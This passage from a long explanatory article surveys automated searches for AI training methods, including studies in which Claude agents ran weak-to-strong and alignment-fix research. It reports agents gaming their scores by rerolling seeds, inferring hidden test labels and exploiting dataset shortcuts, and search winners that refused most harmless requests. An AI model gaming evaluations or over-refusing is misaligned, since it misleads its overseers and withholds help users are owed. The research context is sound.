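so the two are the same quantity, apart from how they treat values near zero. The agents had changed the formatting penalty and another setting at the same time. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may reflect the whole package, and they call their explanations hypotheses.

Withheld tests help here, as they do in searches for pretraining changes. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a generator of discovery tasks that creates the test code only after the agent has submitted its algorithm. They used it to tune an agent's instructions on 1, 5, 10 or 30 tasks and rated the results on a chess-style scale. On datasets that the agent could experiment with, the instructions tuned on 5 tasks scored slightly higher than those tuned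 on 30, by 1063 to 1047. On hidden datasets they scored lower, by 978 to 1067, so choosing between the two on the familiar datasets alone would have picked the wrong instructions.

### Losses learned on a simulated ant

A search can avoid noisy judges by using a setting where the true reward is known. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) did this in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, using the physics simulator MuJoCo. In their task, which imitates fine-tuning, a simulated four-legged ant that can already walk must learn to walk without using one of its legs. It learns only from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, with the better walk in each pair labelled.

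The search looked for three functions, $\psi$, $\phi^{-1}$ and $g$, in the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\psi\big(\pi(\tau_w)\big) + \lambda\, g\Big(\phi^{-1}\big(\pi(\tau_w)\big) - \phi^{-1}\big(\pi(\tau_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ are the preferred and rejected walks. The first term rewards imitating the preferred walk, and the second rewards making it more likely than the other. Each function was a small neural network that could only increase. Evolution strategies trained 256 ants at a time with slightly different objectives and scored them by their true reward.

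With 30 percent of the labels wrong, an ant trained with the best learned objective earned a reward of 3,417. Ants trained with plain imitation of the preferred walks, the best existing method in the main comparison, earned 2,049, and those trained with DPO earned 1,519. An ant trained directly on the true reward earned 3,900.

When the search had a fixed $g$, it essentially rediscovered an existing method, CPO, and the result worked about as well on text as CPO does. The objectives with a learned $g$, which had won on the ant, did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suggest two reasons. The recorded walks cover most of what an ant can do, while a preference dataset covers a tiny part of what a model can write, so an objective that keeps pushing the model may move it toward answers that nobody rated, much as training can over-optimize a reward model. The functions were also learned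 only from log probabilities between −14 and −8, and their shape is irregular outside that range. This second problem is similar to what went wrong with DiscoPOP at $\beta = 0.01$.

A lesson that people drew from the experiments did transfer. The successful objectives kept improving the preferred behavior even after it had become more likely than the alternative, and imitation helped when labels were wrong. Alfano and colleagues wrote a new method by hand, TA-MPO, which begins with imitation and gradually switches to SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the starting model. On three combinations of 7-billion-weight model and dataset, TA-MPO won between 35 and 42 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, a higher share than DPO won in each case.

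Part of that lead comes from longer answers. On Mistral, TA-MPO had a win rate of 41.6 percent to DPO's 32.8, but correcting for length narrowed this to 30.6 versus 29.5. On one of the other two combinations, DPO was ahead after the correction.

Results on the ant task also predicted the details poorly. Alfano and colleagues tried three schedules for switching from imitation to SimPO. The schedule that switches late and abruptly came last on all four ant datasets in the main comparison but first on all three language-model tests, where the schedule that did best on the ant came last. Three schedules are too few to establish a trend, but a search on the ant would have rejected the schedule that worked best for text.

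### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 alternative losses, most of them designed by people, to see whether changing the loss helps at all. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with each loss and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In five runs per loss on a model with 1.5 billion weights, DPO averaged 49.8 percent. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, none of the alternatives was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2 percent.

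That does not show that all the losses are equal. The best alternative, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points but still failed the significance test, because five runs per loss leave a lot of uncertainty. Li estimates that the experiment could detect differences as small as one point, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO's result. Li also used each loss's default settings without tuning them. The study does suggest that any gains from a new loss are modest, and that a search needs many more than one run per candidate to find them.

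The differences were also smaller on tasks other than the training task. Five methods whose scores spanned 19 points on GSM8K were within about half a point of each other on harder competition problems and on general reasoning tests.

Li then compared a smaller set of methods at several model sizes. SimPO was the worst at 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, so a search run on the smaller model would have discarded it.

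Many runs ignored their random seeds because of a software bug, which weakens this result. Li repeated the experiments at 1.5 billion weights with working seeds and got the same ranking. But at 3 billion, most methods have one valid run, and DPO's two runs differ by 4 points. For several methods, the repeated runs at 7 billion weights show no variation, which is what the bug would produce, so they probably amount to one run each.

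The 7-billion-weight models also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while the main experiments on smaller models trained all the weights. Li found little difference between the two approaches at 3 billion weights but didn't have the hardware to compare them at 7 billion. All sizes shared one learning rate. DPO and SimPO also shared a $\beta$ of 0.1, although SimPO divides log probabilities by answer length, so the same value has a quite different effect.

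The biggest problem is answer format. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. A more flexible rule extracts a number from whatever the model wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under both rules in Li's original runs.

| Model | 3 billion, strict | 3 billion, flexible | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | not reported |
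| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO is behind DPO at both sizes, and the reversal disappears. But the flexible rule must also have missed some correct answers, because SimPO's strict score at 7 billion weights is higher than its flexible one. Perhaps the model went on to write other numbers after the answer. If each method gets the better of its two scores, SimPO has 85.8 percent and DPO 85.0, which is effectively a tie on 1,319 problems. SimPO probably did catch up with DPO as the models grew, since it was well behind under both rules at 1.5 billion weights, but much of its jump from worst to best came from formatting.

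The results in the 3-billion-weight columns are more worrying. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each raised the model's strict score by 6 to 7 points but lowered its flexible score by about 19. Unless the flexible rule badly misread the trained models' answers, training made the models better at presenting answers but worse at finding them, and this would have registered as progress in a search guided by the strict score.

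## A weak-to-strong method that gave no gain on a production model

In the search that produced DiscoPOP, GPT-4 wrote the loss functions and a fixed program did all the training and testing. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open problem in alignment and let them plan, run and interpret the experiments themselves. On small models, the agents' best method scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a complete solution, while two human researchers had reached 0.23. When the team tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

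### Weak-to-strong supervision

Alignment training depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If models start doing work that people can't check, such as writing a million lines of complicated code, human ratings will contain more mistakes, and models may learn to repeat them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem with a weak model in the role of the human. The weak model, or teacher, labels a set of examples, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels. The student may copy the teacher's errors. But if it already understands the task from pretraining, flawed labels can be enough to show it which task to do.

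To measure success, researchers compare three accuracies: the teacher's, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and the student's after training on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

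Suppose the teacher picks the better of two answers 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach a ceiling of 80 percent with correct labels. If the student reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. With the same teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.23 means an accuracy of 64.6 percent, and 0.97 means 79.4 percent. The PGR is negative if the student ends up worse than its teacher. Noise affects the PGR more when the gap is small: if only 5 points separate the teacher from the ceiling, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.2.

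Measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, so researchers can compute the PGR only on tasks that people can already grade. The methods, however, are meant for tasks that people can't grade.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. The PGR was typically around 0.5 on language-understanding tests, but usually only about 0.1 on preference data from ChatGPT's development. The chat preference task that Wen and colleagues gave their agents was therefore one of the harder settings.

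### Nine agents and one dataset

Each automated alignment researcher (AAR) was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with an isolated workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and submitted predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models was large and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

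The task was to judge which of two chat answers is better. The training examples came from two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined unseen examples from the same datasets with out-of-distribution examples from two other sources, the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

Each agent also received a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, these agents still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents less effective because it kept them from testing an idea with quick experiments before committing to it.

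With the starting directions, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The comparison favored the agents, which started with the humans' code, worked more hours and could invent new methods. The agents also used test scores to guide their search, so the 0.97 is probably inflated by some lucky results, but luck is very unlikely to explain most of the gap.

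The table lists five of the agents' methods. All of them use the teacher's labels, but with different criteria for which labels to trust.

| Method | PGR | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategies | 0.93 | A direction in the student's activations that seems to track truth, and answers that stay the same when the order is swapped |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The student's own judgments before training |
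| Overlap density | 0.75 | Labels that fit the student's internal grouping of the examples |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Examples on which the teacher is confident |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Examples on which the student's loss falls most during training |

One of the simple methods, the MDL curriculum, trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It only requires that the student can learn, so it might carry over to other models more easily than the methods above it in the table, but Wen and colleagues don't report testing that.

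### The EM posterior method

The team applied a method called EM posterior to Sonnet 4. It estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects the teacher's labels before the student is trained on them.

Before any training, the method shows the student a prompt with two answers, A and B, and records the margin, which is the log probability of the single token "A" minus that of "B". Three different prompts, for example, each with the answers in both orders, give six margins per pair. The method converts their average into a prior, $p$, the probability that A is better before it consults the teacher.

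The method then describes each pair by four features: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the teacher. From these features, $x$, it estimates two rates:

$$\mathrm{TPR}(x) = \sigma(a\cdot x + a_0), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(x) = \sigma(b\cdot x + b_0)$$

TPR is the probability that the teacher chooses A when A is better, and FPR is the probability that it chooses A when B is better. The method has no correct labels, so it picks the values of $a$, $a_0$, $b$ and $b_0$ that make the teacher's labels most probable.

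If the teacher chose A, Bayes' rule combines the two sources of evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{A better})}{P(\text{B better})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(x)}{\mathrm{FPR}(x)}$$

Suppose TPR is 0.7 and FPR is 0.4, so the teacher's choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.75. If the student's prior for A is 0.12, the odds rise from 0.136 to 0.239. That is a probability of only 0.19, so the corrected label favors B even though the teacher chose A.

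The method next sharpens the high-confidence labels, softens the others, and trains the student on the result. It then runs two rounds of expectation–maximization (EM). Each round re-estimates the teacher's error rates using the student's predictions, then retrains the student on the new labels. After training, the student answers without the teacher or the correction step.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

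Wen and colleagues applied EM posterior to Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. Their best configuration improved the held-out evaluation by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the method's benefit did not carry over to this model.

According to the technical post, the method tested on Sonnet 4 was EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The post reports no production test of the method that reached 0.97. Press coverage often names the wrong method. Anthropic's summary says the team tested the agents' most effective method on Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the "winning method" had failed.

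The test also can't show that scale caused the failure, because the student, the data and the training infrastructure all changed at once, and Wen and colleagues tested no models of intermediate size. They report the result in points instead of PGR, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement there was. The 0.5-point gain was the best of several configurations, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

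### Why weak margins stop the method

Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to the Sonnet 4 base model's weak judgments. On the production data, the model gave the two answer letters nearly equal probability, which they say left too little signal to correct the labels.

By the Bayes formula, with the error rates from the example, the method overturns a teacher's choice of A only if the prior for A is below 0.36. A prior of 0.48 rises to 0.62 once the teacher has chosen A, so the teacher's label stands even if it is wrong. If most priors are that close to 0.5, the student trains on slightly softened copies of the teacher's labels.

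Weak margins also make it harder to estimate the teacher's error rates. The probability that the teacher chooses A is

$$p\,\mathrm{TPR}(x) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}(x)$$

When $p$ is 0.5, this is the average of the two rates. Rates of 0.7 and 0.4 then predict the same labels as rates of 0.4 and 0.7, so the labels alone are not enough to distinguish the first teacher from the second, which would be wrong more often than right.

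Developers could check for this problem before any training by measuring the margins on a few thousand production examples. The check requires no correct labels and little compute.

### Poor elicitation or missing knowledge

The margins may not have captured all of the base model's knowledge. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited its judgments badly, since they only tried making it choose between two letters. They suggest letting the model reason before it chooses, or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations.

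Earlier experiments at Anthropic support this suspicion. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that pretrained models' direct judgments were often no better than guessing. On pairs of chat answers from the Alpaca dataset, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was right about 50 percent of the time. The team then searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from the others. Training on those labels raised accuracy to 68.0 percent, while training on labels from human raters gave 65.5 percent.

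A modified version of the search also worked on the Sonnet 4 base model. Starting from 5,000 unlabeled pairs, it produced a reward model that averaged 79 percent accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. An assistant trained against that reward model did about as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels. The base model therefore contained usable information about what people prefer in chat answers. But most of the reward models in that study scored close to chance on the two hardest sets of comparisons. If the production data consist largely of pairs of good answers that are hard to rank, better elicitation may not help much.

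Strong margins would carry a different risk, because a model can be confident about the wrong thing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested prompting methods and simple classifiers on a model's activations, all without correct labels for the task. On a dataset of political claims, most of these methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt clearly specified truth. They did not test weak-to-strong methods, but EM posterior relies on the same kind of judgment, so a student with a confident bias could overrule a correct teacher.

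CCS with evolution strategies, which had a PGR of 0.93, is exposed to the same problem. In its second stage, it adjusts the student's weights to increase

$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p_{\mathrm{swap}})|\big)\;|2p - 1|$$

where $p$ is now the probability that the student chooses the answer shown first, and $p_{\mathrm{swap}}$ is the same probability after the two answers trade places. The score is high when the student is confident and sticks to its choice after the swap. A student that always chose the longer answer would have $p = 1$ and $p_{\mathrm{swap}} = 0$ whenever the longer answer came first, for a perfect score of 1. An initial round of training on the teacher's labels makes this less likely, but the score itself contains nothing about which answer is better.

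Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against. Wen and colleagues could see that the method gave no gain on Sonnet 4 because they had a held-out evaluation, which a team supervising a model on work that nobody can grade would not have.

### Transfer to math and code

Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks with the same small models. The student judged whether solutions to math problems, and then to programming problems, were correct. The team could retune the hyperparameters but not change the methods.

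The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human baseline. The agents had not developed the method on math, so the math result is good evidence that its 0.97 on chat was not mainly luck. Another method reached 0.75 on math but lowered performance on code. It depended heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker on code than on math.

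EM posterior seems to have failed on Sonnet 4 for the same reason. The code result makes this explanation more plausible, because the student in that experiment stayed the same size and only the task changed. A larger model is a problem for this kind of method only if its untrained judgments are less useful, and on many tasks they should be more useful.

### How the agents exploited the scoring

Some of the agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next one. They also worked out some of the hidden test labels from how the score changed with their submissions.

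Other agents found patterns in the data that made the teacher unnecessary. In the math dataset, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so a method could choose that answer. In the code dataset, an agent grouped solutions by which language model had apparently written them, because some models were right more often than others. Agents also ran the programs to check whether they worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.

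No one on the team had predicted these exploits, although they had tried to make the datasets resistant. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty would not reveal the label. When they patched one weakness, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. The team used chat preferences for the main search because that dataset was harder to exploit. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

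### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

Out-of-distribution tests are the standard way to expose such patterns, which researchers call shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell stars from moons. The network could use their shape or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Both rules work on more pictures of the same kind, so finding out which one it learned requires pictures with objects of random sizes, where counting pixels no longer works.

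On math and code, Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring ideas built on patterns in the datasets also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, so the tests failed as a safeguard. The tests probably left those patterns in place. The math test used problems from a different source, the AIME contest, but the most common answer to a contest problem can still be the right one. The code test used harder problems, but a language model's programs still resemble each other on those. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut uses, and a team that hasn't noticed the shortcut doesn't know which feature to change.

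This is direct evidence of quiet failure. The PGR was high and a separate test confirmed it, but the student had not learned to make better use of a weak teacher, which was the purpose of the research. When DiscoPOP trained a model toward the wrong preference, a separate classifier detected it, but here the separate test supported the wrong conclusion. Wen and colleagues don't report how many ideas failed this way, so the finding shows that quiet failure can happen in automated alignment research but not how common it is.

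The same ideas would do more harm on a larger model with no correct labels. If a team grouped programs by author to train a large model to check its own code, all the programs would have the same author, so the groups would carry no information about which ones work. The team would have two good test results from the small model, but without correct labels it couldn't compute a PGR to check whether the method worked on the large one.

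Reading a method can reveal problems that tests miss. For example, if a method never uses the teacher's labels, a reader can see at once that it is not weak-to-strong supervision, whatever its score. Wen and colleagues found the agents' ideas understandable and checked them in far less time than inventing them would have taken. They expect checking to become harder if future searches reward only outcomes, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible. They also recommend letting agents work on several datasets from the start and testing the results on new ones.

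### Failures in both directions

Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may not work on large ones, and may be worse than what agents would discover by working directly on large models. In their experiments, most ideas based on reinforcement learning or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) failed because the small models were not capable enough, though the same ideas might succeed on a stronger student. A method discovered on a large model could also fail on a small one if it needs the model to make good judgments before training.

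Burns and colleagues had already found a method that would have failed small-scale tests. It adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. For small students, this was slightly worse than ordinary training on the teacher's labels. For the largest student with the weakest teacher, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Small students probably didn't benefit because they had less knowledge of their own to be confident about.

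Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing methods, so they could test on a larger model and new tasks. Wen and colleagues' agents worked with only one pair of models, and the Sonnet 4 trial came after the search had ended. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reported more successful transfer to larger models, for methods aimed at specific faults such as deception.

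## Automated fixes for ten alignment failures, tested on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed the weak-to-strong study by four months and shares two authors with it. It also tested automated alignment researchers, but on problems that are easier to score. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The fixes for all ten also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, whereas the earlier study's method produced no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4. This is the best evidence so far that discovered alignment methods can transfer to larger models, although the increases in size were small.

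### How the agents searched

The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. They started from four other agents' survey of published methods. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score, and tried again. The agents shared their code and results so they could build on each other's work. In total they proposed 1,601 methods.

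This setup made it harder to cheat than in the weak-to-strong study, where cheating had been a problem. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and they had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. Before each training run, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained on text from a larger model. Without the second rule, an agent could have written ideal answers itself and trained the small model to imitate Claude. That method wouldn't help train the most capable model, which has no better model to imitate.

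A monitor that reviewed the agents' work afterwards still found 39 attempts to cheat. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

### A score that punishes one-sided fixes

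The team measured each fault with three to five benchmarks of about 200 examples each. For a benchmark $b$ on which a perfect score is 1, the closed fraction is

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the model's score before the fix. On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the baseline was 0.577. A method that raised it to 0.75 would close 0.173 of a gap of 0.423, or 41 percent.

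The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these fractions, which for $k$ benchmarks is the $k$-th root of their product. Suppose one method closes 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on two others, while a second method closes 35 percent on all three. Their ordinary averages are nearly equal, at 33 and 35 percent. The geometric mean of the first is only 13 percent, because

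$$(0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.05)^{1/3} \approx 0.13$$

and that of the second is still 35. If the first method left even one benchmark at its baseline, its score would be zero.

The best sycophancy method scored 26 percent overall. It closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on another, so it must have closed less than 10 percent on the third.

### Gains on the small models

The table shows the best score for each fault, along with the larger model on which the team later tested a leading method.

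| Fault | Small model | Gap closed (%) | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | Qwen3.5 2B | 96 | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0 |
| Deception (stating a known falsehood under pressure) | Gemma 2 2B | 82 | Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | Qwen3.5 2B | 79 | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 67 | Olmo 3 7B | 1.8 |
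| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | 60 | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 57 | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39 | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26 | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0 |

Each score is the highest of many noisy ones, usually about 150, so it is somewhat too high. The team also picked models with plenty of room to improve, so the small model differs from fault to fault.

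The fixes also weakened other abilities, which the score didn't measure. A method had to pass a check on general knowledge, grade-school math and IFEval, a test of how exactly a model follows instructions. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could drop by up to 11 to 13 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the reward-hacking fix lowered the math score by 10 points. Each IFEval drop is within the margin of error, but noise would rarely lower all ten scores. The first version of the paper says that the methods preserve general capability, while the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says they "largely" do.

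The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 percent over several runs. The humans had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test or revise it, so the comparison mostly shows the value of repeated attempts.

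### Inside the deception fix

The winning method against deception first records the model's answers to simple factual questions asked without pressure. It then repeats the questions with pressure added, such as the offer of a tip for a pleasing answer, and trains the model to give its original answers.

The method also plants a statement in a passage that the model has to continue. If the statement is false, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model learns to correct it. In an otherwise identical passage with a true statement, the model learns to accept the statement and continue, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything. Other examples contain harmless formatting instructions, which the model learns to obey.

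The deception fix may have transferred partly because the correct answers in its training data come from the model itself, so running the same program on a larger model produces new data from that model's own knowledge. Three quarters of all the proposed methods used the model's own outputs in some way. DiscoPOP and VeLO, by contrast, carried over numbers chosen on other models or at other settings. But the deception fix assumes that the model's answers are right when it isn't under pressure. If they are wrong, the training reinforces the error. Consistency training of this kind can also entrench misaligned tendencies that a model already has.

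The agents mostly refined published ideas. For power seeking, 95 percent of their methods used preference optimization, usually DPO. For sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Building on published ideas probably made the methods more likely to transfer, and the same may be true of the reinforcement learning rules that Goldie and colleagues obtained from a language model.

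A side experiment on sycophancy tested whether the loss or the data mattered more. When the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap if they could use any data and 6.0 percent if they could use only unmodified public datasets. Allowing a KL term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself raised the best result to 18.7 percent. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4 percent, mainly by also shifting the copy's internal activations away from sycophancy to make it a better teacher. The team ran each condition only once and didn't check these methods on other tests.

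### Held-out benchmarks

For each fault, the team hid one benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

These tests vary in difficulty. For prompt injection, the agents worked with attacks hidden in text, and the held-out benchmark tested a model that uses software tools. For power seeking, the agents had already used games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures, for scoring, and the held-out test used different games from the same collection. Every held-out benchmark had to test the same cause of the fault as the benchmarks the agents used. The deception tests, for instance, cover lying under pressure but not lying on instruction, which may need a different fix.

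Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each fault, taking the one with the best held-out score into the remaining tests. This makes that score slightly too high. The effect should be small if they chose among about three methods, as they did in a related analysis, because luck adds only about 0.8 standard errors to the best of three scores, compared with about 2.6 to the best of 150.

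### Petri audits

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, was the strongest test on the small models because neither the agents nor the team used its scores to choose these methods. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks with the model under test to try to bring out a particular fault. A judge model then reads the conversation and rates the worst behavior in it from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring behavior with such numbers is "inherently reductive".

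In conversations of one, three and five turns, the treated models scored better than the untreated ones for almost every fault and length, though the size of the improvement varied a lot. For two faults, the team also audited lower-ranked methods in three-turn conversations.

| Method's place in the search ranking | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
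| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The best possible audit rating is 1, so the fraction of the gap closed can be calculated for the audit too. The prompt-injection fix closed 86 percent of the gap, about as much as on its benchmarks. The deception fix closed only 28 percent, compared with 82 percent on its benchmarks. An auditor could still get seriously dishonest behavior from a model that looked mostly fixed on the benchmarks. Petri is a harsh test because it judges each conversation by its worst moment, but the same standard applied to prompt injection, so harshness alone doesn't explain the deception result.

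The table also shows that, above roughly the middle of the ranking, a higher search score predicted little further improvement. On deception, the reported method did no better than the middling one, and the method near the bottom did worse than no treatment, even though its search score was above zero. This resembles the meta-overfitting in the search for Lion. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks at that point, that small models may be close to the safest behavior they can manage, or that progress may continue too slowly to detect. Four methods per fault are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

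In another experiment, the agents could train only with methods that a judge model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the winning method from this search scored 34 percent on the benchmarks, against 23 percent for the winner of the ordinary search at a similar number of attempts, but it did worse in the audit. For power seeking, the winners of both searches scored 41 percent, and the surprising method was much safer in the audit. In both cases, choosing by benchmark score would not have identified the safer method.

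### Transfer to larger models

To test transfer, the team ran each chosen training program on a larger model and compared it with the untreated version. Performance on the held-out benchmark still improved for all ten faults. In the Petri audits, the treated models did as well as the untreated ones or better. The paper charts these results without giving exact values, so it is hard to say how much of each gain carried over.

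Even a modest increase in size can make an alignment method fail, as Mahadik and colleagues found with their DPO settings. In four of the ten transfer tests here, the larger model also came from a different family. For example, the power-seeking fix was transferred from Meta's Llama to a Microsoft model 4.7 times its size. Success on a different starting model is encouraging because it could not have been predicted by plotting results against size.

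But 4.7 times is small compared with the gap to a frontier model. Going from 3 billion weights to a trillion would take nearly four such increases. VeLO fell behind only on models at least 20 times larger than almost all of those in its meta-training, so a test on models 4.7 times larger might not have revealed its decline.

The models in the transfer test were probably also not capable enough to recognize that they were being tested. The largest had 14 billion weights, and in separate audits the judge found almost no sign of such awareness even in untreated models with 32 and 72 billion. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a larger model would behave well only during tests.

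### Searches that used one benchmark

Scoring each method on several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on a third, both of which the main search had included.

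Yet the same method closed 69.4 percent of the gap on the held-out benchmark. Anyone relying on that test alone would have approved a method that failed on two of the three benchmarks it hadn't been trained to improve. The main study also has only one held-out benchmark per fault, so much of its protection against narrow fixes comes from using varied benchmarks in the search.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69 percent of the gap on its team's benchmark in the first team, 24 percent in the second and 79 percent in the third. On three benchmarks that a team hadn't used, its winning method raised or lowered the average score by at most 0.03.

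Testing on a single benchmark also made it easier for methods to score well by refusing more requests of every kind. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 95 percent of the gap, compared with 43 percent for those that passed. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, when passing required at least 58 percent. Its jailbreak score alone would have placed it among the safest models.

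### Searching on 32 and 72 billion weights

Developers can avoid the transfer problem by searching on the large model itself. The team did this with two open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week with eight GPUs per agent, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per model. By comparison, training around 160 methods for one fault in the main study took about 80 GPU-hours.

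These searches tackled ten safety problems at once, a partly different list that included self-harm and child safety. Benchmarks for all ten would have taken too long, so the agents optimized Petri scores from 548 conversations per attempt. If a method improves $k$ of the ten problems and closes a fraction $c_i$ of the gap on each of those, its score is

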